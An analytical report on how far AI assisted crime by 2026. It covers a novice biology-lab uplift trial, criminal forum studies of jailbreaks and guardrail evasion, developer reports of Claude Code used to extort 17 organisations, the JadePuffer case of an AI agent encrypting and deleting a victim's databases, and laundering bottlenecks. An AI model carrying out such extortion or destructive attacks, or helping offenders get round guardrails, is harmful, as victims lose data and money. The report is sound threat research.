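*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models, which had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, help beginners with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers.

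The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have reduced a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of novices to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The results make it very unlikely that AI of that kind enables 40% of novices to finish in eight weeks. They don't rule out that it doubles a small chance of success, since a ratio of two is well inside the interval. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

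AI did help with parts of the work. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Combining the results, they estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

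This is what we would expect if the harder tasks were weak links. AI helped most with a task that more than half of the control group could do anyway, while nearly everyone failed the other two core tasks. On one of those, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake that a novice would have had trouble recognising. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

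The trial is therefore some evidence that physical skill limits novices, although it can't separate the effects of poor manual skill from those of bad advice. It is much weaker evidence about trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and already know the techniques.

The trial also left out several obstacles. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, whereas somebody acting alone would have to find a place to work and buy supplies from companies that may screen orders. Participants didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks. But the trial was harder than real life in one respect, because participants couldn't ask an experienced person for help.

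### Old models and volunteers with nothing at stake

Trials with people take months to run and publish, and the models improve in the meantime. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5, one of the models that Aguirre and colleagues tested, came out in August 2025. At that rate, models would handle tasks about ten times as long by December 2026, and some recent models have improved faster. A 2025 finding of little or no uplift in hacking is therefore weak evidence about current models.

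Laboratory results may go out of date more slowly, because a better model doesn't improve a beginner's manual skills. But it could recommend the right materials, and Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology models already make fewer errors when recommending them. Their trial can't show how many more people would have finished if the advice had been correct.

Volunteers also face different incentives from criminals. The laboratory participants earned an hourly wage whether or not they succeeded, plus a bonus for finishing the programme, and nobody in these trials risked prison. Some people who could do the task would never commit the crime. A determined offender, however, can keep trying for much longer than eight weeks and pay a specialist to do the part that AI does badly. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help.

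They also recommend that future studies focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For ransomware, that would mean testing whether AI makes victims more likely to pay. For fraud, researchers could work with a bank to test whether AI helps a false identity pass the bank's checks, or helps a mule's account avoid suspicion for a few more days.

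## Field observation: where criminals use AI and where they do not

Criminals choose which work to give to AI, unlike volunteers in an experiment, who do the tasks researchers set. Until the end of 2025, most criminals seem to have given it rather little. Attacks with AI tools rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. The evidence on both periods comes from offenders' conversations, cases that AI developers and security companies detected, and victims' reports.

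### Underground forums up to December 2025

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, published by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas in March 2026, is the largest study of what offenders write to each other about AI. They searched for AI-related words in a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

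Software sorted these by topic, and the researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about programming with AI. On its own, the model's selection would have overstated how much offenders talk about programming. In the random threads, other uses were far more common.

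Most of those uses were small ways of making money. People filled websites with AI-written text to earn advertising revenue, ran social media bots, sold hastily made e-books and conducted some kinds of romance scam. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code, but beginners got little out of AI and did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Chatbots advertised as unrestricted drew many requests for free access and hardly any reports of success. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT.

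The researchers explain this by arguing that most cybercrime already runs on code somebody else wrote, so programming was not what held these businesses back. They consider dull logistical work, including administration, cash-out and dealing with customers, a key barrier to growth. That view comes mainly from earlier research, such as the interviews with bored booter operators. In the new threads, almost nobody discussed using AI agents for this work, and the researchers could find no market for such a service. If the researchers are right, AI had mostly eased a step that was not the binding constraint.

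The lack of agents may simply reflect their limits in 2025. The researchers point out that most legitimate companies hadn't managed to automate their work with agents either, and expect new criminal markets to appear once companies do.

They also argue that a method that worked would have led to guides and tools for sale, even if its inventors kept quiet. That is reasonable for open forums, but the collection excludes invitation-only groups. The argument may also be less reliable for AI than for older technology, because nobody needs to sell a criminal version of a tool if an ordinary subscription does the job. When forum users asked for bots that behave like people, others generally told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offer.

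### Guardrails and crowded markets

The researchers also concluded that guardrails, the refusals and filters built into AI models, limit large-scale criminal use even though a determined person can get around them. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its restrictions, were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Jailbreaks for open-weight models kept working, but those models were generally slower and much less capable.

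The effect resembles PayPal's action against booters. If a jailbreak lasts seven days and finding the next one takes three, a business that depends on it cannot operate 30% of the time. This is a serious problem for an automated service with customers, though only a nuisance for a person with one question. An offender who can do the same work with an open-weight model loses no time, so the protection depends on open-weight models staying worse at that work.

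Prices provide some further evidence that guardrails hinder criminals. One seller charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real woman, which would make little sense if every image generator produced them freely. The researchers suggest tracking such prices to measure how well some guardrails work. They are openly critical of AI companies, so they had little reason to exaggerate how well the companies' safeguards work. But the finding rests on complaints and advertisements, without a comparison group.

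The other limit they describe is saturation. People who ran websites full of AI-written text reported that revenue fell from 2024 onward, and they blamed Google's AI summaries and users who asked chatbots instead of searching. Many responded by producing more pages, each of which earned less. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to AI companions instead, and that exposure to automated messages had made the remaining targets warier. Some switched to fewer, more personal conversations at higher prices. In these trades, AI made content and conversation easy to produce, and there are now too few people willing to read or reply.

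### TRM Labs' index by crime and stage

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) describes much faster change. TRM, which traces cryptocurrency, scored AI adoption across four kinds of crypto crime at 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024. Each crime's score combines how common AI is, how many stages of the crime involve it, and how advanced the use is. TRM then rates each crime as Horizon (the lowest level), Emerging, or Mature (the highest).

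| Crime | Level | Finding and deceiving victims | Carrying out the crime | Laundering and cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Mature | Target lists, lures, deepfakes | Automated conversations | False identities for accounts |
| Hacks | Emerging | Fake job applicants, phishing | Searching code for known flaws | Laundering little changed, false identities for accounts |
| Ransomware | Emerging | Phishing | Malware, a few largely automated attacks | None seen in on-chain laundering, false identities for cash-out |
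| Drugs | Horizon | Product photos, logos | No evidence in synthesis | No evidence |

TRM reports that the share of scam complaints in which AI was part of the scam grew about 13-fold from 2022 to 2025. That share includes scams that only use AI as bait, such as a fake "AI trading" platform, which may involve no AI. Among crypto scams with active websites, 17% claim to sell an AI product.

The number of romance-baiting scams TRM tracks rose 164% in a year, while losses reported to the FBI rose 24%, from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2025. This is only a hint of saturation. It would mean the average scam took less than half as much as before if both figures covered the same scams and period, but they don't, and TRM may also have become better at finding scams.

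Hacks of cryptocurrency businesses and software more than doubled, from 83 in the first half of 2025 to 201 in the first half of 2026. But eight of the 2026 hacks, about 4%, caused 75% of the losses. TRM attributes $600 million, or 61% of the total, to North Korea, which implies total losses of about $980 million. The other 193 hacks averaged about $1.3 million each, so if the 118 additional hacks were that size, they added roughly $150 million, about 15% of the total. TRM thinks AI is helping more people exploit routine flaws in published code, which would mainly increase the number of small hacks. The largest thefts began with deceiving people. AI might help with that too, but TRM hasn't shown that it played a part in those thefts.

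TRM found that ransomware offenders use AI at stages from choosing targets to negotiating, but it found no AI use in on-chain laundering, the movement of ransoms between cryptocurrency addresses. TRM suggests that existing services already automate laundering so well that AI adds little. It places the bottleneck at the conversion of cryptocurrency into ordinary money, where offenders need verified accounts and money mules. They buy AI-made identity documents for this step. However, a public ledger doesn't record whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent ordered a transfer, so TRM could easily miss AI use in laundering.

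Drug buyers distrust online markets that look AI-generated because they take that look as a sign of poor security. Some dealers post AI-made product photos, and buyers have learned that a photo no longer proves the dealer has the drug. Analysts warn that AI could help chemists design precursors that the law doesn't yet cover, but TRM has not observed this. The drug trade's slow adoption of AI fits the evidence from chemical controls, since an AI model can't supply materials.

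### How far to trust the index

A rise in the index from 28 to 54 doesn't mean that AI-assisted crime has doubled, because the index doesn't measure the share of crime that uses AI. Two of its three components, the number of stages and the sophistication of the AI, can rise after a few documented cases, even if ordinary offenders have changed nothing. TRM says the total is weighted but doesn't list the weights in its account of the method. Where TRM can't measure AI use directly, its own experts estimate the score.

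TRM sells investigation software to more than 600 government agencies and financial institutions. It benefits if customers believe that criminals are adopting AI quickly and that investigators need AI to keep up, and it argues both in its report. This makes its more modest findings somewhat more credible, such as that drug markets are reluctant to use AI and that ransom payments have not grown. The laundering finding is harder to judge, because TRM also benefits if criminals keep moving money in ways its tools can trace.

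### Reports by AI developers

AI developers can see what an offender asked a model to do, which forums and blockchains don't show. TRM Labs describes two cases that Anthropic found in 2025. In one, an offender used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, for nearly all the work of stealing data from at least 17 organisations and extorting them. The demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. In the other, someone sold ready-made ransomware for $400 to $1,200 to buyers who didn't need to know how to program.

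The extortion case shows that one offender with AI could handle many victims, but victims don't always pay. At the 15% payment rate Coveware found for extortion based on data theft alone, two or three of the 17 victims would have paid. The ransomware kit seems less important, because the software was never the hard part and the buyer saved perhaps $800 to $1,600 compared with the $2,000 source code that the NCSC and NCA mentioned.

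Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws. Google, which runs both an AI business and a large security business, has also found malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code, though TRM notes that this malware is still a prototype.

Developers see only the offenders they catch using their own models, and they choose which cases to publish. Publishing a case exposes a failure of the company's safeguards, which discourages disclosure, but it also advertises the company's monitoring and the power of its models. Developers' reports therefore prove that a kind of misuse has occurred, but not how common it is. Offenders who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in these reports.

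### JadePuffer

An AI agent has also carried out a ransomware attack in which the victim could not recover its data by paying. Clark (2026) describes the attack in *JADEPUFFER*, written for Sysdig, the cloud security company that gave the operator that name. Sysdig reconstructed the attack from commands it captured on the first machine the agent entered. From there the agent reached a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. It also diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. Clark cites this as part of the evidence that no human was directing each step.

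The agent displayed the encryption key once and never stored it or sent it anywhere, so nobody could have restored the records, even if the victim had paid the ransom. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, so a language model might have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark can't tell whether JadePuffer controls it.

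Expel, another security company, disputed that the attack had no human behind it. In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes her colleague Aaron Walton, who argues that a person, apparently an amateur, directed the model. He cites the operator's failure to make sure the key was saved and to provide their own Bitcoin address, though Clark leaves the second point open. Still, Clark doesn't know where the agent got the database server's password, so a person may have supplied it along with the target. Both accounts could be right if an unskilled person chose the victim and the agent did the technical work.

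JadePuffer may have earned nothing, but its victim's data loss was worse than in an ordinary ransomware attack, where paying offers some chance of recovery. Failure to collect ransoms protects victims only if it leads offenders to give up, and Clark points out that an operator who runs an agent on a stolen account pays almost nothing for the attack. Such attacks could also make victims trust all gangs even less, which would reduce the income of competent ones.

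The missing key was easy to fix. Sysdig reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, that the operator had returned with purpose-built ransomware that preserves the key in a form the operator can recover. The ransomware targeted files used for AI models, and Clark estimates that rebuilding one model costs $75,000 to $500,000. The new note asked victims to email the operator, but Sysdig found no payment website, no leak site and no sign of stolen data. So within about three weeks the operator had solved the technical part of collecting a ransom, but the rest of the extortion business remained basic.

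ZeroFox, which also sells security services, had not seen packaged tools for such attacks for sale when it commented on the case. It considered the agents unreliable and likely to produce ransom demands that don't work. It expected the next such attack to come from an obscure group rather than one of the ten leading gangs. But an established gang already has negotiators and launderers, so it could gain much more from a reliable agent than JadePuffer did.

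### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Britain's NCSC warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026; reported in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers had used AI agent software, which security testers originally developed for legitimate work, against organisations in several sectors. They combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

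This weakens two conclusions from the forum study, whose data end nine months earlier. Open models are now good enough for attackers to use, so guardrails on commercial models probably restrain attackers less. The lack of a criminal market for agents also matters less when offenders can adapt security-testing tools.

The NCSC doesn't think the attackers have gained any new ability. It found that they exploit familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC expects this may change. The noise helps only defenders who monitor their networks. Attackers who can search thousands of networks with little effort don't need to avoid notice in most of them, as long as some have no working detection.

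The NCSC gave no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown. Part of its job is to persuade organisations to improve their security, so it has a reason to stress both the danger and the effectiveness of ordinary precautions. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If that is right, most criminals will still want money and have to collect it.

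The table below uses counts from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), in which Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, summarises data breaches that businesses reported to it after unauthorised access to their systems.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Known to affect over 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
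| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

The daily rate of breach reports was five times as high in early October as in September. Large breaches grew about as fast as the total, so the increase doesn't come only from businesses reporting more trivial cases. Reports had already been rising for months. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month, and April's figure was already well above that.

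The number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. When a business has given its data to a contractor, both may report the same breach, so an attack on one contractor with many clients could produce many reports. The figures are also preliminary and leave out financial and telecommunications companies.

The regulator's table doesn't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools but gives no count. The timing fits the NCSC's warning, so AI is a plausible cause of much of the October jump. Neither source shows whether the attackers earned more money.

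### Twice as many software flaws, and a steady share exploited

AI has also made it much easier to find flaws in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November 2026. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable.

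A stable share can sound reassuring, but it means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too:

2025: 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670

2026, to mid-November: 100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

If flaws continue to appear at the same rate, the total for 2026 will be about 1,600. If attackers had been able to exploit only a fixed number of flaws a year, the extra discoveries would have lowered the share to about 0.7%. So the capacity to exploit flaws doesn't seem to have been the binding constraint, unless AI increased that capacity at the same time.

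Attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands, so the number of victims could rise by much less or much more than the number of exploited flaws. Attackers need time to exploit a newly published flaw, so the final share for 2026 could be higher. Finding a flaw also helps defenders, because the software's maker can then fix it.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. But the 1% exploitation rate for AI-discovered flaws is only slightly below the general rate of 1.4%, so AI's extra discoveries still add many exploited flaws.

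AI also produces a lot of worthless material about exploits. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck reviews publicly posted code and articles that claim to demonstrate an attack. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 that year, putting it on pace to review about 40% more than in all of 2025. It rejected postings on the code-sharing site GitHub most often because they contained no exploit code, and fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws. An inexperienced attacker may therefore have to search through more worthless postings to find an exploit that works.

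Defenders have a similar sorting problem, since most organisations can't repair every flaw immediately. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritising flaws by whether attackers are exploiting them, whether the affected system is exposed, and how much damage an attack would do. The advice is sensible, but VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers exploit, so it benefits from the message that the total is overwhelming and only a small part of it matters.

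### Conflicts between the sources

Google and the NCSC disagree about how much exploitation has risen. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitations had grown by almost 100%. This fits VulnCheck's finding that the exploited share held steady while the total doubled. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, a month later, officials said experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. The NCSC warned of a marked rise in attacks only three weeks after that statement.

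The organisations may disagree partly because they count different things, since the number of exploited flaws can double while the number of serious incidents in Britain barely changes. The NCSC may also have prepared its annual report before it had much information about the autumn. Exploited flaws probably did rise substantially, because Google and VulnCheck agree on this, but their agreement is little evidence of how many victims there were.

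The forum study and TRM Labs disagree more fundamentally. TRM writes that the minimum skill needed for crime has collapsed, while the forum researchers found no significant reduction in the skill barrier up to the end of 2025. The forum study is better evidence about ordinary offenders in that period, because the researchers sampled their conversations systematically, whereas TRM gives weight to the most advanced cases. The forum study is also biased, since successful criminals have good reasons not to post and the researchers were sceptical of AI from the start. Its findings are out of date for the second half of 2026, so the NCSC's warning and the figures from Japan should count for more in that period.

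Both sources found little or no sign of AI in the movement of criminal money. Their agreement is encouraging because they used such different evidence, but both could have missed launderers' use of AI. A professional launderer is unlikely to explain his methods on an open forum, and the blockchain doesn't show what software he used.

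## Records of cash-out and detection: whether the next constraint is loosening

Cash-out has not been a fixed limit on fraud in recent years. Victims told the FBI that they lost $3.31 billion to investment fraud in 2022 and $6.57 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026). The number of reports rose 57% and the average loss rose 26%. Banks recover some of this money, but offenders must still have had ways to receive about twice as much in 2024 as in 2022. They either had spare capacity in 2022 or acquired more by 2024.

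Neither explanation requires AI. Cash-out includes moving cryptocurrency between wallets, getting accounts past identity checks, and finding people who will lend an account or carry cash. AI is much better suited to some of these tasks than to others, so it could loosen one constraint on cash-out without loosening another.

### Moving cryptocurrency between wallets

Criminals were already using ordinary software to launder money before generative AI. Chainalysis, in a chapter that Asia Times republished, estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. Some run "Black U" services, which sell cryptocurrency that they openly describe as coming from hacks and scams. On several of these services, customers enter an amount and an address, and the website processes the transaction automatically.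 In the last quarter of 2025, Black U services cleared very large transactions in 1.6 minutes on average.

Services that rely on people's accounts were less consistent, and Chainalysis describes them as "predominantly manual". One vendor warned that same-day requests depended on whether mules or staff were free, and charged an extra 30,000 yuan (about $4,220) for long trips. If the wallet transfers took two minutes and finding a free mule took six hours, making the transfers instantaneous would shorten the whole process by about half a percent.

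Black U services also grew fastest, reaching $1 billion in total receipts within 236 days, compared with 1,277 days for money mule services. Automation alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because software can also mix and swap coins, and the services that do this took longest of all, at 1,790 days. Demand probably mattered as well.

Wallet services seem to have far more capacity than ransomware needs. Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransoms for 2025, which is 1% of the $82 billion, so doubling ransoms would have added only about 1% to what launderers handled. A shortage of this kind of laundering is therefore unlikely to explain the flat ransom payments, unless launderers avoid ransomware money because investigators follow it closely.

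Some launderers do specialise in it. *Takedown of Major Cryptocurrency Laundering Service "AudiA6"* (Riehle, 2026) reports that police closed a service that ransomware groups used and that investigators suspect of laundering over €336 million from 2022 to 2025. That averages €84 million a year, about a tenth of annual ransoms, though other cybercriminals also used the service.

The totals are rough. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* quotes Chainalysis's estimate of over $16 billion for the Chinese networks and TRM Labs's estimate of over $100 billion. The two companies presumably define the networks differently. Small changes from year to year are hard to trust when estimates of the total differ sixfold.

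### Identity checks at banks and exchanges

AI has helped criminals obtain some accounts. In a November alert, FinCEN (2024) described a rise since 2023 in banks' reports of suspected deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video made with AI. Criminals had opened accounts with identity documents that banks suspected were AI-made, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from scams, cheque fraud and other crimes. This is direct evidence for the second position, because a verified account is one of the things AI seemed least able to supply. But FinCEN did not report how many accounts or how much money was involved, so the alert does not show how much difference this makes.

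An account obtained this way may not last. FinCEN found that banks often detected the false documents later, when they looked again at the papers a customer had submitted or investigated odd transactions. The amount a launderer can move depends on both the supply of accounts and their lifespan:

money moved = accounts opened × money per account per day × days before closure

A launderer who opens 100 accounts a month and puts $2,000 a day through each moves $6 million if the bank closes them after 30 days. If AI doubles the number of accounts but the bank's second review closes them after 10 days, the total falls to $4 million.

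Instant payments make that second look less useful. *Following the Fraud*, from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes. If one large payment passes through on the first day, closing the account on the second achieves little. The launderer then needs a steady supply of new accounts more than lasting ones, and AI-made documents could help open new accounts.

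Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, goes further than FinCEN. Its *Money laundering update 2026* (May 2026) names false identities, fake documents and the laundering of scam proceeds as growing uses of AI. Several of the agencies and companies that contributed thought AI might also automate the concealment of money and reduce the need for human facilitators. That would be a much larger change than better fake documents, because criminals could then do without professional launderers. But AUSTRAC presents this as its contributors' judgement, gives no cases or figures for it, and found that the main laundering channels were still those of 2024. In AUSTRAC's press release, its chief executive said more cautiously that technology was in some cases "automating what used to be manual laundering techniques". Europol's forecast for 2026 is also general. According to Riehle's summary,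 Europol expects autonomous AI to automate parts of the criminal process and increase the scale of online fraud, neither of which need include laundering.

British figures don't show a surge in false identities. They come from Cifas, a non-profit body whose members, including banks and telecoms companies, record cases in the National Fraud Database. Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025* attributes the year's identity fraud partly to generative AI, but the number of cases fell by 3%, to about 242,000. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports a 9% rise in the first half of 2026, to nearly 130,000. Identity fraud involving bank accounts, the kind most relevant to laundering, rose by 10% in 2025, to over 63,000 cases, according to Cifas, which attributes that year's overall decline to criminals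 taking over existing accounts instead.

Recorded cases grew by about a tenth a year, which would be surprisingly slow if AI had made banks' identity checks easy to pass. But a bank that accepts a convincing false identity records a new customer rather than a fraud, so the number of recorded cases could even fall as forgeries improve. The data are therefore evidence against a large increase in poor forgeries, but they provide little evidence about good ones.

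### Recruiting money mules

Criminals can avoid forgery by recruiting people with genuine identities. Robertson's trade article *Money mules as a service* reports that they increasingly do this because many fraud checks focus on whether the customer's identity is real. Continued recruitment suggests that AI-made identities are an imperfect substitute, since criminals would have less need for real people if the forgeries worked well enough.

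It is hard to tell whether the number of money mules is growing. Robertson gives Cifas's total for 2024, and Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* gives the change for early 2025. The later figures come from Cifas itself.

| Period | Suspected mule cases in Britain | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 34,000 | −8% |
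| First half of 2025 | Not given | −17% |
| All of 2025 | Over 22,000, in a new category | Not given |
| First half of 2026 | Over 13,000 | +69% |

The 69% rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, but the 17% fall implies about 14,000 if the 2024 cases were spread evenly over the year. The two percentages are evidently based on different definitions, and Cifas introduced a new filing category for money mules. If the 2025 total and the 2026 figure both use the new category, about 14,300 cases came in the second half of 2025, slightly more than in the first half of 2026. Much of the apparent surge may therefore reflect members starting to use the category.

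Better detection, which Britain's reimbursement rule encouraged, could also raise the number of recorded muling cases. If muling grew by 20% while the share that banks detected rose from 10% to 14%, recorded cases would rise by 68%.

AI could plausibly help with recruitment, which is mostly persuasion. The U.S. Treasury describes recruiters who use social media, job forums and messaging apps, and mules who believe they are helping a romantic partner or doing an ordinary job. In a small trial, AI agents won people's trust in conversation. Robertson writes that gangs use AI to recruit but gives no case or number. Mules recruited by a very persuasive AI could still be arrested, though many may not know about that risk. In the first half of 2026, 57% of British mule cases involved people under 30.

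False identities can also let each recruit launder more money. Mules working for Chinese laundering networks can operate dozens of accounts at several banks under different names, according to the U.S. Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) describes an American prosecution in which the defendant allegedly oversaw 150 companies and 170 bank accounts used to launder about $20 million. That is nearly $118,000 per account, about 13 times the $9,000 that passed through a mule's account in the example from around 2010. The comparison is loose, because no account holder asks a bank to refund drug cash. Still, if one person can control so many accounts, the number of mules is a poor measure of laundering capacity.

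### Professional laundering networks

Chinese laundering networks expanded because of currency rules, not AI. China limits how much foreign currency its citizens can buy each year, and some want more dollars than that. Mexican drug cartels have large amounts of dollar cash in the United States that is difficult to deposit in Mexico. A broker sells a cartel's dollars to Chinese customers in the United States, who pay in China. An associate in Mexico gives the cartel an equivalent sum in pesos almost immediately, so no cash has to cross a border.

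FinCEN linked 137,153 bank reports from 2020 to 2024, covering about $312 billion, to Chinese money laundering networks. Real estate transactions made up $53.7 billion of that total, according to *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Congressional Research Service explains that FinCEN searched for reports that involved people with Chinese passports and contained certain keywords. Many of these people may only have been trying to avoid China's currency limits, so the total isn't a measure of criminal proceeds.

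The UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC, attributes scam groups' continued success to their ability to launder money through cryptocurrency and underground banks, according to *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, an April 2025 press release on Scoop. UNODC's July 2026 assessment of South-East Asia also documents criminals' use of deepfakes and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. Fortune's (2026) summary of the same assessment links AI to stealing from victims, but links laundering only to "new technologies". A news summary may blur this distinction, but the distinction fits the evidence from criminal forums and TRM's index that AI has so far affected deception more than moving money.

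Other criminals depend less on these networks. Europol found that about 70% of criminal groups active in the European Union use only basic laundering techniques, as Money Laundering Bulletin reports in *Three in ten crime groups in EU use professional launderers, underground banking*. The other 30% could still handle most of the money if they are the largest groups.

### What launderers charge

A rising fee for the same service would suggest that laundering is scarce, and a falling fee would suggest spare capacity. For drug cash, the fee fell sharply before generative AI existed. Urben (2023), in *Testimony of Mr. Christopher Urben*, told Congress that in 2018 the team he supervised at the US Drug Enforcement Administration was receiving reports that Chinese networks charged cartels 1–2% and delivered the money immediately. The older method, a black market in pesos, cost 7–10% and took a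 week or more. A 2024 indictment that Paul, Weiss quotes gives similar ranges.

| Service | Price | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Drug cash, peso black market | 7–10% | Before 2018, Urben |
| Drug cash, Chinese networks | 1–2% | 2018, Urben |
| Drug cash, traditional methods | 5–10% or more | 2024 indictment, Paul, Weiss |
| Drug cash, Chinese networks | 0.5–2% | 2024 indictment, Paul, Weiss |
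| Proceeds of romance, email and investment scams | Usually 20% or more | Sentencing in 2025, U.S. Treasury |
| Payments from sexual extortion | About 20%, plus a middleman's share | Guilty pleas in 2025, U.S. Treasury |
| Tainted cryptocurrency | Sometimes sold at 10–20% below market | Chainalysis, in Asia Times |

The fee for laundering drug cash is low partly because the broker also earns money from the Chinese buyers of the dollars. Suppose it costs a broker $60,000, including compensation for risk, to handle $1 million. If Chinese buyers pay a 5% premium for the dollars, the broker needs only $10,000, or 1%, from the cartel. If China lifted its currency limits and the premium disappeared, the cartel's fee would rise to 6% even though laundering was no harder. So the fall in fees indicates slack, but the slack depends on Chinese demand for dollars and could disappear without any action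 against launderers.

Cheaper laundering also adds less to criminal profits than the drop in fees suggests. A trafficker who pays 1.5% instead of 8.5% keeps $98.50 of every $100 instead of $91.50, about 8% more. Faster payment and the ability to launder larger sums may matter more to the trafficker than the lower fee.

The 20% fees in the two fraud cases are twice the 10% commission in Florêncio and Herley's old example, but they paid for a different service, so the difference may not reflect greater scarcity. The people who handled the sexual extortion payments collected them from victims through ordinary payment apps, converted them to Bitcoin and sent them to a middleman in Nigeria. A fee for that work has to cover the risk of arrest. The U.S. Treasury notes that fees vary widely with the difficulty of collecting, laundering and delivering the money. Two prosecutions are too few to establish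 a trend, but the gap between 1% and 20% suggests that people who will receive stolen payments are much scarcer than brokers who will take cash.

Repeated price quotes for one service would be better evidence. Chainalysis found that informal currency traders post their exchange rates openly on Telegram, so researchers could record the rates each month and compare them with the amounts traded. If AI-made identities were easing a shortage of accounts, the price of renting an account should fall while the number on offer rises.

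### Laundering that official records miss

Police and bank records include only laundering that somebody noticed. The U.S. Treasury reports that the median loss in sentenced American money laundering cases rose from $208,000 to $526,000 over five years. The department considers the increase consistent with criminals using new technology, including AI, to make their schemes larger and faster. But prosecutors may have chosen larger cases. Sentences can also come years after the crime, and the latest ones counted were from 2024, too early to reflect much recent progress in AI.

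Counts of suspicious-activity reports depend heavily on who files them. In some Australian sectors, a few firms file the vast majority of reports and many have never filed one, according to AUSTRAC (2025). Since July 2026, Australian lawyers, accountants and estate agents have also had to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Reports could therefore increase after that date because more businesses are looking for suspicious activity, even if there is no more of it.

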